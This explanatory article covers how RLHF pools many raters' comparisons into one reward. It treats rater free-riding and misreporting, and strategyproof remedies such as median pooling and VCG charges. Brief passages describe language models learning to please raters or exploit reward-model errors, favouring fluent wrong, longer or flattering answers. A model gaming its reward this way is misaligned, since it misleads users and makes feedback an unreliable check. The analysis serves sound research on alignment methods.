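# Free-riding and misreporting when AI is trained on feedback from many raters

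## How many people's ratings become one training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model just continues whatever text it receives, and it reproduces harmful or useless material as readily as good material. Developers want an assistant that answers helpfully and safely. They have no formula for that, but people can look at two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward, then trains the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes it as the dominant method of its kind. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, treats it as one part of a longer process that now also includes training on problems with automatically checkable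 answers.

Raters make the choices, and most do it for a living. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Developers usually buy the work through specialised companies. A smaller contract costs around 500,000 dollars and might deliver weekly batches of comparisons over six weeks. Raters can also be AI models, which many developers use to replace some or all of the human judgements. The leading companies have not made public how they mix the two.

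### From a choice to a reward

The process starts with a prompt, such as a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. The model writes two responses, and a rater picks one. Some developers collect more detail. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two responses before training on it. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

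To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that raters choose the higher-scoring response more often, though not always. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the gap is 1, and 88 per cent when the gap is 2.

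Developers can't collect ratings for every response a model might write, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For each comparison in the data, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model's current scores give to the rater's choice. The error is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average error small, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones across the dataset.

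The last step is to train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are only estimates, and poor ones for outputs unlike those that raters compared. Without it, the language model learns to produce bad text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

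*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Training raises the probability of each chosen response and lowers that of each rejected one, relative to the starting model. This works because the language model that best meets the objective above determines the differences in reward between responses, so the developer can rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities.

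### Many raters, one score

The formula doesn't include who made the choice. When several raters have judged the same pair, developers may first combine their labels, for example by majority vote. More often, the labels of many raters go into one dataset, and the reward model fits them as if one slightly inconsistent person had given them all. Rawat points out that this yields a single score that depends on who compared what and on the loss function the developer chose, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same property because it uses the same comparisons in the same way.

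If 70 per cent of the labels on a pair favour response A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. At least three situations could produce that split. Every rater might find the choice hard and pick A seven times in ten. Alternatively, 70 raters in 100 might always want A and the other 30 always want B. Or raters might pick A nine times in ten when they read the responses, but half the time flip a coin without reading them (half of 90 plus half of 50 is 70). The reward model is the same in all three cases, although the first needs no remedy, the second is a conflict of values and the third is bad work.

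It is hard to trace a fault in the trained model back to one rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Preference labels usually have no right answer to check against, because raters may legitimately differ. The finished model's performance is also a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort, since developers train on labels from a mix of raters and evaluate the model on dozens of metrics. Because of this attribution problem, a developer cannot wait for the finished model and then pay each rater according to how their labels affected it.

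Developers can partly trace a reward model's errors to individual labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how the model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if a given label counted slightly more. They applied the method to a public Anthropic dataset and had people re-examine 100 labels that it flagged, of which 47 turned out to be wrong. The exact calculation is infeasible for reward models built on large language models, so they approximated it and compressed the stored data for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The developer also needs trusted comparisons suited to the fault in question. To find labels that overvalue length, for example, the developer could use a set in which the better answer is always short. The method measures a label's effect on the reward model but not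 on the AI trained with that model, and it doesn't show whether the rater behind a flagged label was lazy, mistaken or dishonest.

### Free-riding, misreporting and inflated outputs

Free-riding means giving little effort while sharing in the pay or the result that others' effort produces. A rater is free-riding if they are given two long answers about a court ruling, pick one at random without reading either, and collect the usual fee. Liu and colleagues note that random labels can also come from raters who are tired or lack the expertise.

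Suppose a careful rating costs the rater 1 dollar of effort and makes the model worth 1 cent more to each of its 1,000 users, including the rater. The group gains 10 dollars of benefit for 1 dollar of effort, a net gain of 9 dollars, but the rater receives only 1 cent of the benefit and so loses 99 cents. If all 1,000 users made one careful rating each, everyone would receive 10 dollars of improvement for 1 dollar of effort. But a user who made no rating while the other 999 did would gain 9.99 dollars, compared with a net 9 dollars for each user when everyone rates, so each user has an incentive to free-ride.

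Economists call such an improvement a public good because everyone enjoys it, whether or not they contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions for free-riding, and the example meets all of them. Each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one person's decision hardly affects what the others do. The problem arises here because the group is large. If the same 10 dollars were split among only five people, each would gain 2 dollars, and a careful rating would be worth making for selfish reasons alone.

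Wages alone do not remove the problem. Careful and careless raters receive the same flat fee per label, so the careful rater is still 99 cents worse off. To close the gap, the developer would have to pay at least 99 cents more for a careful rating than for a careless one, which requires telling them apart, at least on average. The attribution problem makes that difficult.

Misreporting means giving a rating that differs from one's true judgement in order to gain influence, pay or a preferred outcome. Unlike a free-rider, a rater who misreports may have done the work thoroughly. Suppose a developer asks five raters how blunt a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and trains it to match the mean. Four raters want a 4 and the fifth wants a 6, so honest reports give 4.4. If the fifth rater says 10, the mean rises to 5.2, closer to what that rater wants and further from what everyone else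 wants. If raters instead choose between paired responses, the same rater can exaggerate by always choosing the blunter one, even when it is plainly too blunt. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of behaviour in raters who misstate their preferences to promote narratives they favour. Raters may also misreport for money. A rater whose bonus depends on agreeing with a supervisor has reason to guess the supervisor's answer and report that instead of their own.

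An inflated output is one that raters judge to be better than it is, which can happen even when they are diligent and honest. Suppose a user asks for a tax deadline, and one response states the wrong date in fluent, confident prose while the other gives the right date with a clumsy caveat. A rater who cannot check the date may well prefer the first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common errors in rating data, and Lambert adds a preference for answers that flatter the user. The reward model learns to score highly whatever features won the comparisons, and the training that follows produces more of them, so a model can get better at pleasing raters without getting better at the task.

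Labels chosen by coin flip shrink the gap between two scores but don't change their order if enough careful labels remain. In the earlier calculation, A still came out ahead, with 70 per cent instead of 90. A rater who saves effort by always choosing the longer response does more harm, because the errors all favour longer responses, and collecting more labels from raters with the same habit does not cancel them.

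### What a rule can promise

Two terms from game theory describe how far a rule protects against misreporting. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write u(report, others) for what a rater gets out of the process, which is the value that the rater places on the trained model plus any payment. Then strategyproofness requires

u(truth, others) ≥ u(lie, others)

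for every rater, every possible lie and every possible set of reports from the others. A majority vote between two responses passes this test, since a rater who prefers A can never help A by voting for B. The mean in the bluntness example fails it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which a lie may pay, but never more than a small fixed amount.

In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each rater's best choice, provided the others are honest too. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because the same inequality has to hold only when everyone else tells the truth, so it no longer applies once raters doubt one another. Suppose a developer pays two raters a dollar each whenever their labels match. If one judges honestly, the other does best by judging honestly too, since honest judgements tend to coincide. But if one always picks the longer response,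 the other does best by doing the same. This is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty because the raters then match every time, while honest raters sometimes disagree. Designers often accept the weaker guarantee anyway, because strategyproof rules can be difficult or impossible to find.

Even a strategyproof rule protects only against lying by a lone rater, not by a group that coordinates its lies. It also depends on each rater having a true judgement to report. A free-rider who has not read the responses has none, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many conscientious raters also have none and make up a preference when asked. Some proposed remedies only get raters to form a judgement, and others only get them to reveal it.

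Kleine Buening and colleagues pool ratings with a form of median instead of the mean, so that raters gain little by exaggerating. Other researchers keep the aim of maximising everyone's total benefit and charge participants for their influence on the trained model, which makes lying expensive. When the same raters return repeatedly, a developer can instead give more weight to those whose past answers proved right. Liu and colleagues propose checking a sample of each rater's work and tying pay to the result, which addresses effort directly. When there is nothing to check answers against, the remaining option is to score raters against one another through peer prediction, which infers the quality of a report from its relation to other people's reports.

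## Choosing a pooling rule that gives little reward for exaggeration

A developer can discourage misreporting by combining ratings in a way that stops a false report from moving the model in the liar's favour. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this without payments, which they consider impractical in many real applications. They change only the calculation that turns many raters' comparisons into one training objective. They assume that raters care only about how the finished model behaves.

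### Ordinary RLHF as a vote

Pooling everyone's comparisons into a single reward model is already a kind of voting. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the model ranks responses by their Borda count, the score used in a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response when a random rater compares the two. The reward model's scores can differ from the Borda counts, but the response with the highest reward is also the Borda winner.

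Under the Borda rule, voters can gain by lying. Suppose three raters compare every pair among four responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7, so A gets the higher score. If the third rater claims that C and D are both better than A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with 7. The third rater lied only about how A compares with C and D, neither of which had a chance of winning.

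The Borda count can also give a poor result when everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Some comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and mildly prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less, although the low-income minority loses far more than the majority gains. Each comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always identify the response with the higher average value from such anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. A low-income student who wants the information therefore has a reason to rank other responses lower than she honestly would.

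The match with the Borda count is exact only under simplified conditions. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, add that RLHF picks the Borda winner only when the penalty for drifting from the starting model has no effect. When the penalty does have an effect, the outcome also depends on the starting model and on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

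Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users by dividing the best attainable average value by the average value that training achieves with honest raters. In the worst case, this ratio grows no faster than β² without the penalty, where β is how closely raters' choices follow their preferences. With the penalty, it grows at least exponentially in β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so skipping the reward model doesn't help.

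### How one rater can shift the result

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently. A developer who records which rater made each comparison can therefore estimate how strong each rater's preferences are, given enough comparisons from that rater. The developer can then train the model that gives the highest total value across raters. This would protect the low-income students, but it would not stop people from exaggerating.

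Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two raters. They describe each response by numerical features and each rater by a weight for every feature. A response's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Suppose the features are technical detail and plain language. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about plain language, with weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The totals the developer sees depend on what rater 1 reports.

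| Rater 1's report | Response | Reported value to rater 1 | Reported value to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0) | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Honest: (1, 0) | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| False: (1, −1) | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| False: (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

When the raters report honestly, a wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike plain language, b wins instead, which raises rater 1's true value from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to 0. Rater 1 loses nothing by pretending, because rater 1 doesn't care about plain language either way.

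The same lie also works when developers maximise the value to the worst-off rater instead of the total, as some would prefer to do. Kleine Buening and colleagues change rater 2's weights to (1/2, 1/2), so that a is worth 1/2 to both raters, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. Honest reports again select a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears worthless to rater 1, and b is selected instead.

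One liar can destroy almost all of the value. Suppose eleven raters can each report weights of up to 1. Ten of them care only about accuracy, each with a true weight of 0.1, and the eleventh cares only about humour, with a true weight of 1. Nobody cares about rhyme. The first response scores almost 1 on accuracy and 0 on humour and rhyme, so it is worth almost 1 in total to the ten raters. The second scores 0.01 on humour, and its rhyme score is very slightly higher than the first response's accuracy score. If the eleventh rater reports a weight of 1 on rhyme, the second response wins narrowly. The total true value falls from almost 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. The lie succeeds because the ten honest raters each report only a tenth of the maximum weight, while the liar reports the maximum.

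### The price of strict strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable social welfare (the total of everyone's true valuations). In the abstract of the first version, they wrote that any such method must perform k times worse than the best one. They added "in the worst case" in the final version. This qualifier matters because the proof uses preferences chosen to be as awkward as possible.

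The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. By this theorem, if a voting rule involves no chance, can elect any of at least three candidates, and never lets a voter gain by lying, then it is a dictatorship, meaning it always elects one particular voter's favourite. To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn each candidate into a response with its own feature, so that raters can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to either always choose one particular rater's favourite or only ever choose from a fixed pair of responses.

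Either restriction can lead to a response with far less total value than the best one available. Suppose ten raters each value their favourite response at 1, their second choice at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the rule selects a response with a total value of about 1 over one with a total value of 9.99. A rule that always chooses from the same two responses can do even worse, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

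Adding chance does not remove the limit. A random dictatorship draws a rater by lottery and uses that rater's favourite response. It is strategyproof, because reports don't affect the draw and the rater drawn does best by having reported honestly. But if each of the ten raters has a different favourite and all share the same second choice, the lottery always produces a response with a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given 9.9.

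Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculated how much value a random dictatorship would lose on choices that people had actually made. They estimated feature weights for 2,387 raters who had compared language model responses, and measured value as the gain over picking between two responses at random. The random dictatorship lost 26.0 per cent of the highest achievable total. The loss was 15.7 per cent for choices about who should receive a kidney, 31.0 per cent for distributing donated food and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems, in which people choose whom a vehicle should spare. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. None of the four datasets resembled the theoretical worst case, in which a random dictatorship loses everything because a few people care intensely and a large majority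 weakly prefers the opposite.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. Each rater must always choose the response they prefer, without noise, and the trained model must face the same mix of two-way choices that the raters judged. The model then behaves, on average, as if a randomly selected rater settled each choice, so lying only raises the chance of the response the rater likes less. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns a developer who pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring response out of many. Noise also brings back the incentive to exaggerate, because a rater who would honestly choose A six times in ten can make the model produce A more often by choosing it every time.

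### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose three raters report how much humour improves a response, with weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The mean is 0.17 and the median is 0.1. If the third rater reports 1 instead of 0.6, the mean rises to 0.30 but the median stays at 0.1. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.1, which would lower it. Similarly, the rater at −0.2 can't lower the median by misreporting. Reporting −1 would leave the median at 0.1 but lower the mean to −0.1, so a developer who used the mean would train the model to be less humorous instead of more.

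The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if each person reports a single number and wants the result as close as possible to their preferred number, no one can gain by misreporting when the median is used (the median is "strategyproof"). El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, contrast it with the mean, which one voter can move to any point. They also point out that the median can be manipulated when the number of voters is even and the developer takes the midpoint of the two middle values. If two people want 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's solution is to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report, so that there is a single middle value.

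With several features, the developer can take the median of each one separately. This coordinate-wise median is also strategyproof, though a group of raters can still gain by misreporting together. An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it isn't strategyproof, and that a lie can bring the result closer to what the liar wants by an arbitrarily large factor. They also cite a 1984 proof that, in two dimensions, any rule must be some form of coordinate-wise median if it is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and changes only slightly when a report changes slightly.

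If raters want the result as near as possible to their own preferred point, the loss from using this rule is modest. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a bound that, with m features, the total distance between the raters' preferred points and the result is at most √m times the smallest possible, however many raters take part. With four features, the total is at most twice the minimum.

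The median's weakness is that it ignores how strong preferences are. If the three weights are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so a developer using the median makes the model less humorous even though the third rater loses more than the other two gain. This is the same outcome as in the Pell Grant case, and here the third rater cannot avoid it, whatever they report. The median also fails to give full weight to the most accurate rater, even when all reports are honest, as *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out.

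### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Raters supply comparisons, not weights, so a developer has to estimate the weights before taking a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a five-step algorithm for this, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's actual choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

1. Compute an MLE for each rater from that rater's comparisons alone.
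2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given the data. It shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. Take one plausible set of weights for each rater and find the median of each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives the full range of plausible medians.
4. Score each model that the developer could train by its value under whichever plausible median is least favourable to it.
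5. Choose the model with the highest of these worst-case scores.

The pessimism in step 4 keeps the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the raters' comparisons contain little information about its outputs.

The algorithm avoids the 1/k limit by also assuming that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently. If each feature can range from −1 to 1, the best model sets a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when the median is negative. Each feature is then decided by a separate majority vote between two options, which is strategyproof. A rater who raises a weight from 0.6 to 1 doesn't change its sign, so their vote stays the same.

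If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a rater's best choice. This is slightly less true when the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy choices, because a small positive weight can look negative and a rater may gain by overstating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration doesn't harm the group, since it only makes the developer more likely to read the sign correctly. But a rater who reverses the sign of a weight risks getting the opposite of what they want.

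For rater i, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons that each rater makes, and δ is a small probability of failure that the developer chooses. The coverage number κᵢ (kappa) is low if rater i's comparisons are informative about every model that the developer could train. It is high if some of those models depend on a feature that hardly varied between the responses the rater saw. Raters can't alter their own coverage number, because it depends on the pairs they receive and not on their answers. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound.

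Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the lost welfare, which is the gap in average value between the best possible model and the one that the algorithm selects. It is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ*,

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model, for the rater whose data covers it worst. The same bound applies whether raters are honest or exaggerate in the harmless way described above. The part before the plus sign is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more raters join. The part after the plus sign comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

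### How well the assumptions hold

Getting enough data is an immediate obstacle. Wojtowicz and colleagues had an average of 57 comparisons of language model responses from each rater, and described the responses by 15 features. This makes √(d/n) about 0.51, before multiplying by the coverage number and the constant. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 6,000 comparisons per rater. The constant can also be large, because a rater who nearly always picks the same response reveals little about how much better it is. As a result, the constant includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and is about 150 if rewards can reach 5.

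The data also needs broader coverage here than in most work on learning from a fixed dataset, where it needs to be informative only about the best model. A rater who lies could push the developer towards almost any model, so the guarantee on lying requires each rater's comparisons to be informative about every model. A developer would have to give every rater a wide variety of pairs to compare and record who answered what, instead of putting anonymous labels into one dataset.

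Adding raters reduces the loss from using a median instead of a mean only if the median approaches the mean as their number grows. This happens when raters' weights are spread symmetrically around the mean. The proof relies on extreme weights being rare, which doesn't guarantee this. If two thirds of a population give humour a weight of −0.1 and the other third give it 0.9, the mean is 0.23, but the median becomes more certain to be −0.1 as the sample grows. The algorithm would then set the feature in the wrong direction however many people took part.

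The assumption that features are independent matters most, because without it even a median over exactly known weights can reward lying. Suppose the developer can choose only between the earlier responses, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0), so that more detail means less plain language. Three raters have weights (1, 0.45), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.45, so a wins with a score of 0.525 against 0.45 for b. The rater with weights (1, 0.45) slightly prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.725. If that rater reports (1, 0), the median weight on plain language drops to 0.2, a's score falls to 0.4, and b wins. That rater gains 0.025, but the total true value to all three raters falls from 1.625 to 1.2.

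El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which the coordinate-wise median isn't a possible outcome. Three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every project is 0, so the rule spends nothing. Written answers involve similar trade-offs. A response can't be as short as possible and also cover every exception, and a refusal to answer a dangerous question can't include the instructions the user asked for.

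Linear rewards, in which a response's value is a weighted sum of its features, have better support. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding the square of each feature would predict people's choices better. For language model responses, it raised accuracy on held-out choices from 74.5 to 77.3 per cent but made the predicted probabilities worse overall. They also estimated that if the version with squares were correct, a developer who ignored the squares would lose 4.0 per cent of the achievable value. The test cannot detect qualities that raters care about but the 15 features omit. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that guarantees of this kind assume the features are fixed, while training may change features that come from the model's own internal representation.

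The guarantee also covers only raters who lie by picking false weights and then answering every question as a person with those weights would. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not analyse raters who judge each pair honestly and then flip selected answers.

No published test shows how the algorithm performs on a language model. The March 2025 version of the paper contains proofs but no experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real judgements of language model responses in their calculations, but they studied other pooling rules and did not train a language model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem in learned methods of collective decision-making.

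Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers compare online videos, uses a related idea. Its scoring system limits how much any one contributor can influence the results, however many ratings that person submits. *Tournesol* (2021) describes this as giving each voter one unit of force, and connects it to a theorem about strategyproofness. The paper also notes that the theorem does not quite apply to the platform, partly because it requires questions about one coordinate at a time, which Tournesol does not ask.

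## Charging participants for their influence on the trained model

A median discourages exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Charging participants money lets a developer take strong feelings into account and still make lying unprofitable. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model with the highest total value to all participants, then charging each participant for the loss their report causes the others. Payments also avoid the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods, because the voting theorem behind that limit assumes no money changes hands.

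### Several groups sharing one model

Sun and colleagues consider a company that sells fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to suit its users. Many customers can't afford their own model, so several groups share one. The groups might be departments of a firm, communities on social media or the two sides of a policy debate. They assume that everyone within a group has the same preferences.

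Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores every possible output. The scores are never negative, and they are scaled so that the highest is 1 or, in a second version, so that they add up to 1. A group therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by ten, but it can distort their relative sizes or claim extra members. A trained model's value to a member is the average true score of its outputs, and its value to the group is that average times the number of members.

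The provider announces its training rule and its charges in advance. It then trains the model that maximises

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ − D,

where wᵢ is the size that group i reports, vᵢ is the model's average score under the reward model that group i reports, and D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each group wants the highest true value it can get, minus what it pays.

### Why lying pays when influence is free

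Suppose two groups, each with one member, share a model that can write only X or Y. Group 1 scores X at 1 and Y at 0.2, and group 2 does the reverse. The starting model writes each output half the time. Both outputs have a total score of 1.2, so training on honest reports leaves the model unchanged, with an expected score of 0.6 for each group.

Now group 1 claims that Y is worth 0. The totals become 1.2 for X and 1.0 for Y, and training shifts the model towards X by an amount that depends on the penalty, D. If D is 0.2 times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ, the new model writes X 73 per cent of the time. Its true value to group 1 rises to 0.785, and its value to group 2 falls to 0.415.

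Sun and colleagues proved that this kind of lie works whatever the other groups report. A group can always gain by understating its least-liked output if it likes some outputs more than others and gives even that output a score above 0. The lie makes that output rarer and the others, which the group likes at least as much, more common. If scores must add up to 1, the group moves the points it takes away to its favourite output. The proof assumes that the trained model has some chance of writing every output.

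A group whose least-liked output already scores 0 can't understate that output's value. The group can often gain instead by misreporting an output of middling value, overstating it if it is better than a weighted average of the alternatives and understating it if it is worse. That average depends on the other groups' reports, so the group needs more knowledge to misreport in the right direction.

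### The charge

Each group pays the difference between the best welfare that the others could have had without it and the welfare that they have with it:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(model trained without group i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with group i).

Here W₋ᵢ is the total value to every group except i, minus the penalty D. Economists call charges of this kind Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, after the three economists who developed them between 1961 and 1973. The original version has no term like D, and a charge that includes one is called an affine maximizer payment.

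A simpler example shows how the charge works. It leaves out group sizes, the scaling of scores and the penalty, and it gives the provider only two models to choose from.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 6 | 2 |
| Value to B | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

If both groups report honestly, the provider chooses X, which is worth 9 to the two groups combined, over Y, which is worth 7. B pays nothing, because A would get 6 from X whether or not B took part. A pays 2, because without A the provider would choose Y, and B would get 5 instead of 3. A is left with 4, which is better than the 2 it would get from Y.

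Suppose B claims that Y is worth 8. Y now wins by 10 to 9, and B's true value rises from 3 to 5. But A's value falls from 6 to 2, so B has to pay 4. B ends up with 1, but would have had 3 if it had reported honestly.

The same reasoning covers every possible lie. B pays A's best value without B, which B can't affect, minus A's value from the chosen model. After paying, B is left with its own true value plus A's reported value, minus a fixed amount. B therefore does best when the provider picks the model with the highest sum of those two values, which the provider will do if B reports honestly. This holds whether or not A is honest, so the rule is strategyproof. Sun and colleagues show that the rule also removes any gain from lying about group size, that no group receives money from the provider, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

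In the earlier case with two outputs, group 1 pays 0.265 if it is honest and 0.472 if it lies. The lie raises the model's value to group 1 by 0.185 but raises the group's charge by 0.207.

For common penalties, including KL divergence, Sun and colleagues proved that any other strategyproof charge equals this charge plus an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. The provider can add an entry fee or give a flat discount, but it can't change how the charge depends on a group's report and keep it strategyproof.

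### Tests on a language model

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. In one test, two groups shared an assistant, and one cared about harmlessness while the other cared about humour. In the other test, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other wanted summaries of high general quality. Existing reward models stood in for the groups. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

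One group then tried two kinds of lie while the other stayed honest. It either overstated its own size, which is simpler, or reported a reward model that gave lower scores to whatever the rival group liked. The second lie requires some knowledge of what the rival wants. The harmlessness group, for instance, might report twice its own score minus the humour score. Both lies got the group a model it valued more when there were no charges, but honesty left it best off in every case once charges applied.

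Another simulation used scores that a different research team had published. It had three groups, with 4 members who cared about helpfulness, 5 who cared about harmlessness and 3 who cared about humour.

| Size claimed by the helpfulness group | Value to that group | Charge | Value minus charge | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
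| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Nothing changed when the group claimed 6 members, because the same model still won. Claiming 8 members more than tripled the group's value and reduced everyone's combined value by about a third.

The results without charges are more informative than those with charges, because they show that participants can gain from crude lies when real reward models are used. To save computation, Sun and colleagues trained a few specialised models, blended them in different proportions and let the provider choose from that list. When the list is fixed and the provider calculates the charges exactly, the theorem guarantees that honesty is the best strategy, so the results with charges were to be expected. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether real groups would understand or trust the charge.

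The charge penalises large exaggerations heavily, but it also gives a group hardly any reason to be precise, because small lies lead to very small losses. In 100,000 simulated cases with five groups and ten possible outputs, one group shifted a little of its reported score from its least-liked output to its favourite. With a shift of 0.001, the group's net loss after paying was only about 1 per cent of what it had gained from the lie before paying. Doubling the shift roughly doubled the gain and quadrupled the net loss, and at a shift of 0.1 the loss was 31 per cent of the gain.

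### When the scores contain errors

The provider may know each group's preferences only approximately. Sun and colleagues proved that if the scores it uses are off by at most ε on any output, a group with wᵢ members can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its reward model. For example, if the scores are off by at most 0.02, a group of 5 can gain at most 0.2, or 0.04 per member. Misreporting can help because it may happen to cancel out an error in the scores. The bound has a factor of 2 because the provider can misjudge both the model it chooses and the one it should have chosen.

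The bound uses the largest error on any output the model could write, including unfamiliar ones, where reward models are least reliable. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if even one output is off by 0.5, the bound equals the most the model could be worth to the group and therefore rules nothing out.

Groups also need a full reward model to report, and many people find it easier to compare two options. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate the payments from comparisons alone. They estimate each participant's costs as a weighted sum of features, as in the median algorithm, and then apply the VCG formula to the estimates. With d features and K comparisons per participant, the gain from lying is at most about

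constant × d × √(log(1/δ) / K),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the median algorithm, this method doesn't need the developer to be able to set each feature independently.

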